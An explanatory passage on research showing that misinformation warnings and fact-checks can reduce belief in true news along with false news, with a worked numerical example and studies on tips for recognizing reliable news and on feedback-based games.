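People who try to protect the public from false information can also create too much doubt. In 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported that warning people about deepfakes did not help them spot manipulated political videos, but made them more likely to think that the videos they watched were fake, even when the videos were real.

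In 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues found a similar problem with more familiar measures. They ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw fact-checks, tips for recognizing false news, or news coverage about misinformation, and then judged true and false statements. All three measures reduced belief in the false statements, but also in the true ones. Hoes and colleagues also tested redesigned versions of each measure, which did not solve the problem.

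A small drop in trust in true news can cause more mistakes than a larger drop in trust in false news prevents, because most of the news people see is true. Suppose you read 100 stories, of which 5 are false. You believe 30 percent of the false ones and 70 percent of the true ones, so you are wrong about 1.5 false stories and 28.5 true ones, or 30 in total. A warning then lowers your belief in false stories by 10 percentage points, to 20 percent, and in true ones by 5 points, to 65 percent. You are now wrong about 1 false story and 33.25 true ones, or 34.25 in total.

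This suggests that advice should also help people recognize what they can trust. In another 2024 study, Sacha Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Hoes tested such advice on 3,919 Americans. One group got tips for spotting false news, another got tips for recognizing reliable news, and a third got both. All three groups became better at telling true stories from false ones. The tips about reliable news made people more willing to believe and share true stories, and also increased their trust in traditional media. The combined tips worked best when three quarters of the stories were true, the most realistic mixture in the experiment.

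Practice with feedback seems to help too. Some online games teach players the tricks used to spread misinformation, but critics found that players often became more suspicious of everything instead of better at telling true from false. In 2024, Johannes Leder and colleagues added an exercise in which players judged headlines and immediately learned whether they were right. This improved their ability to tell true headlines from false ones, probably because they also found out when they had wrongly rejected a true one.
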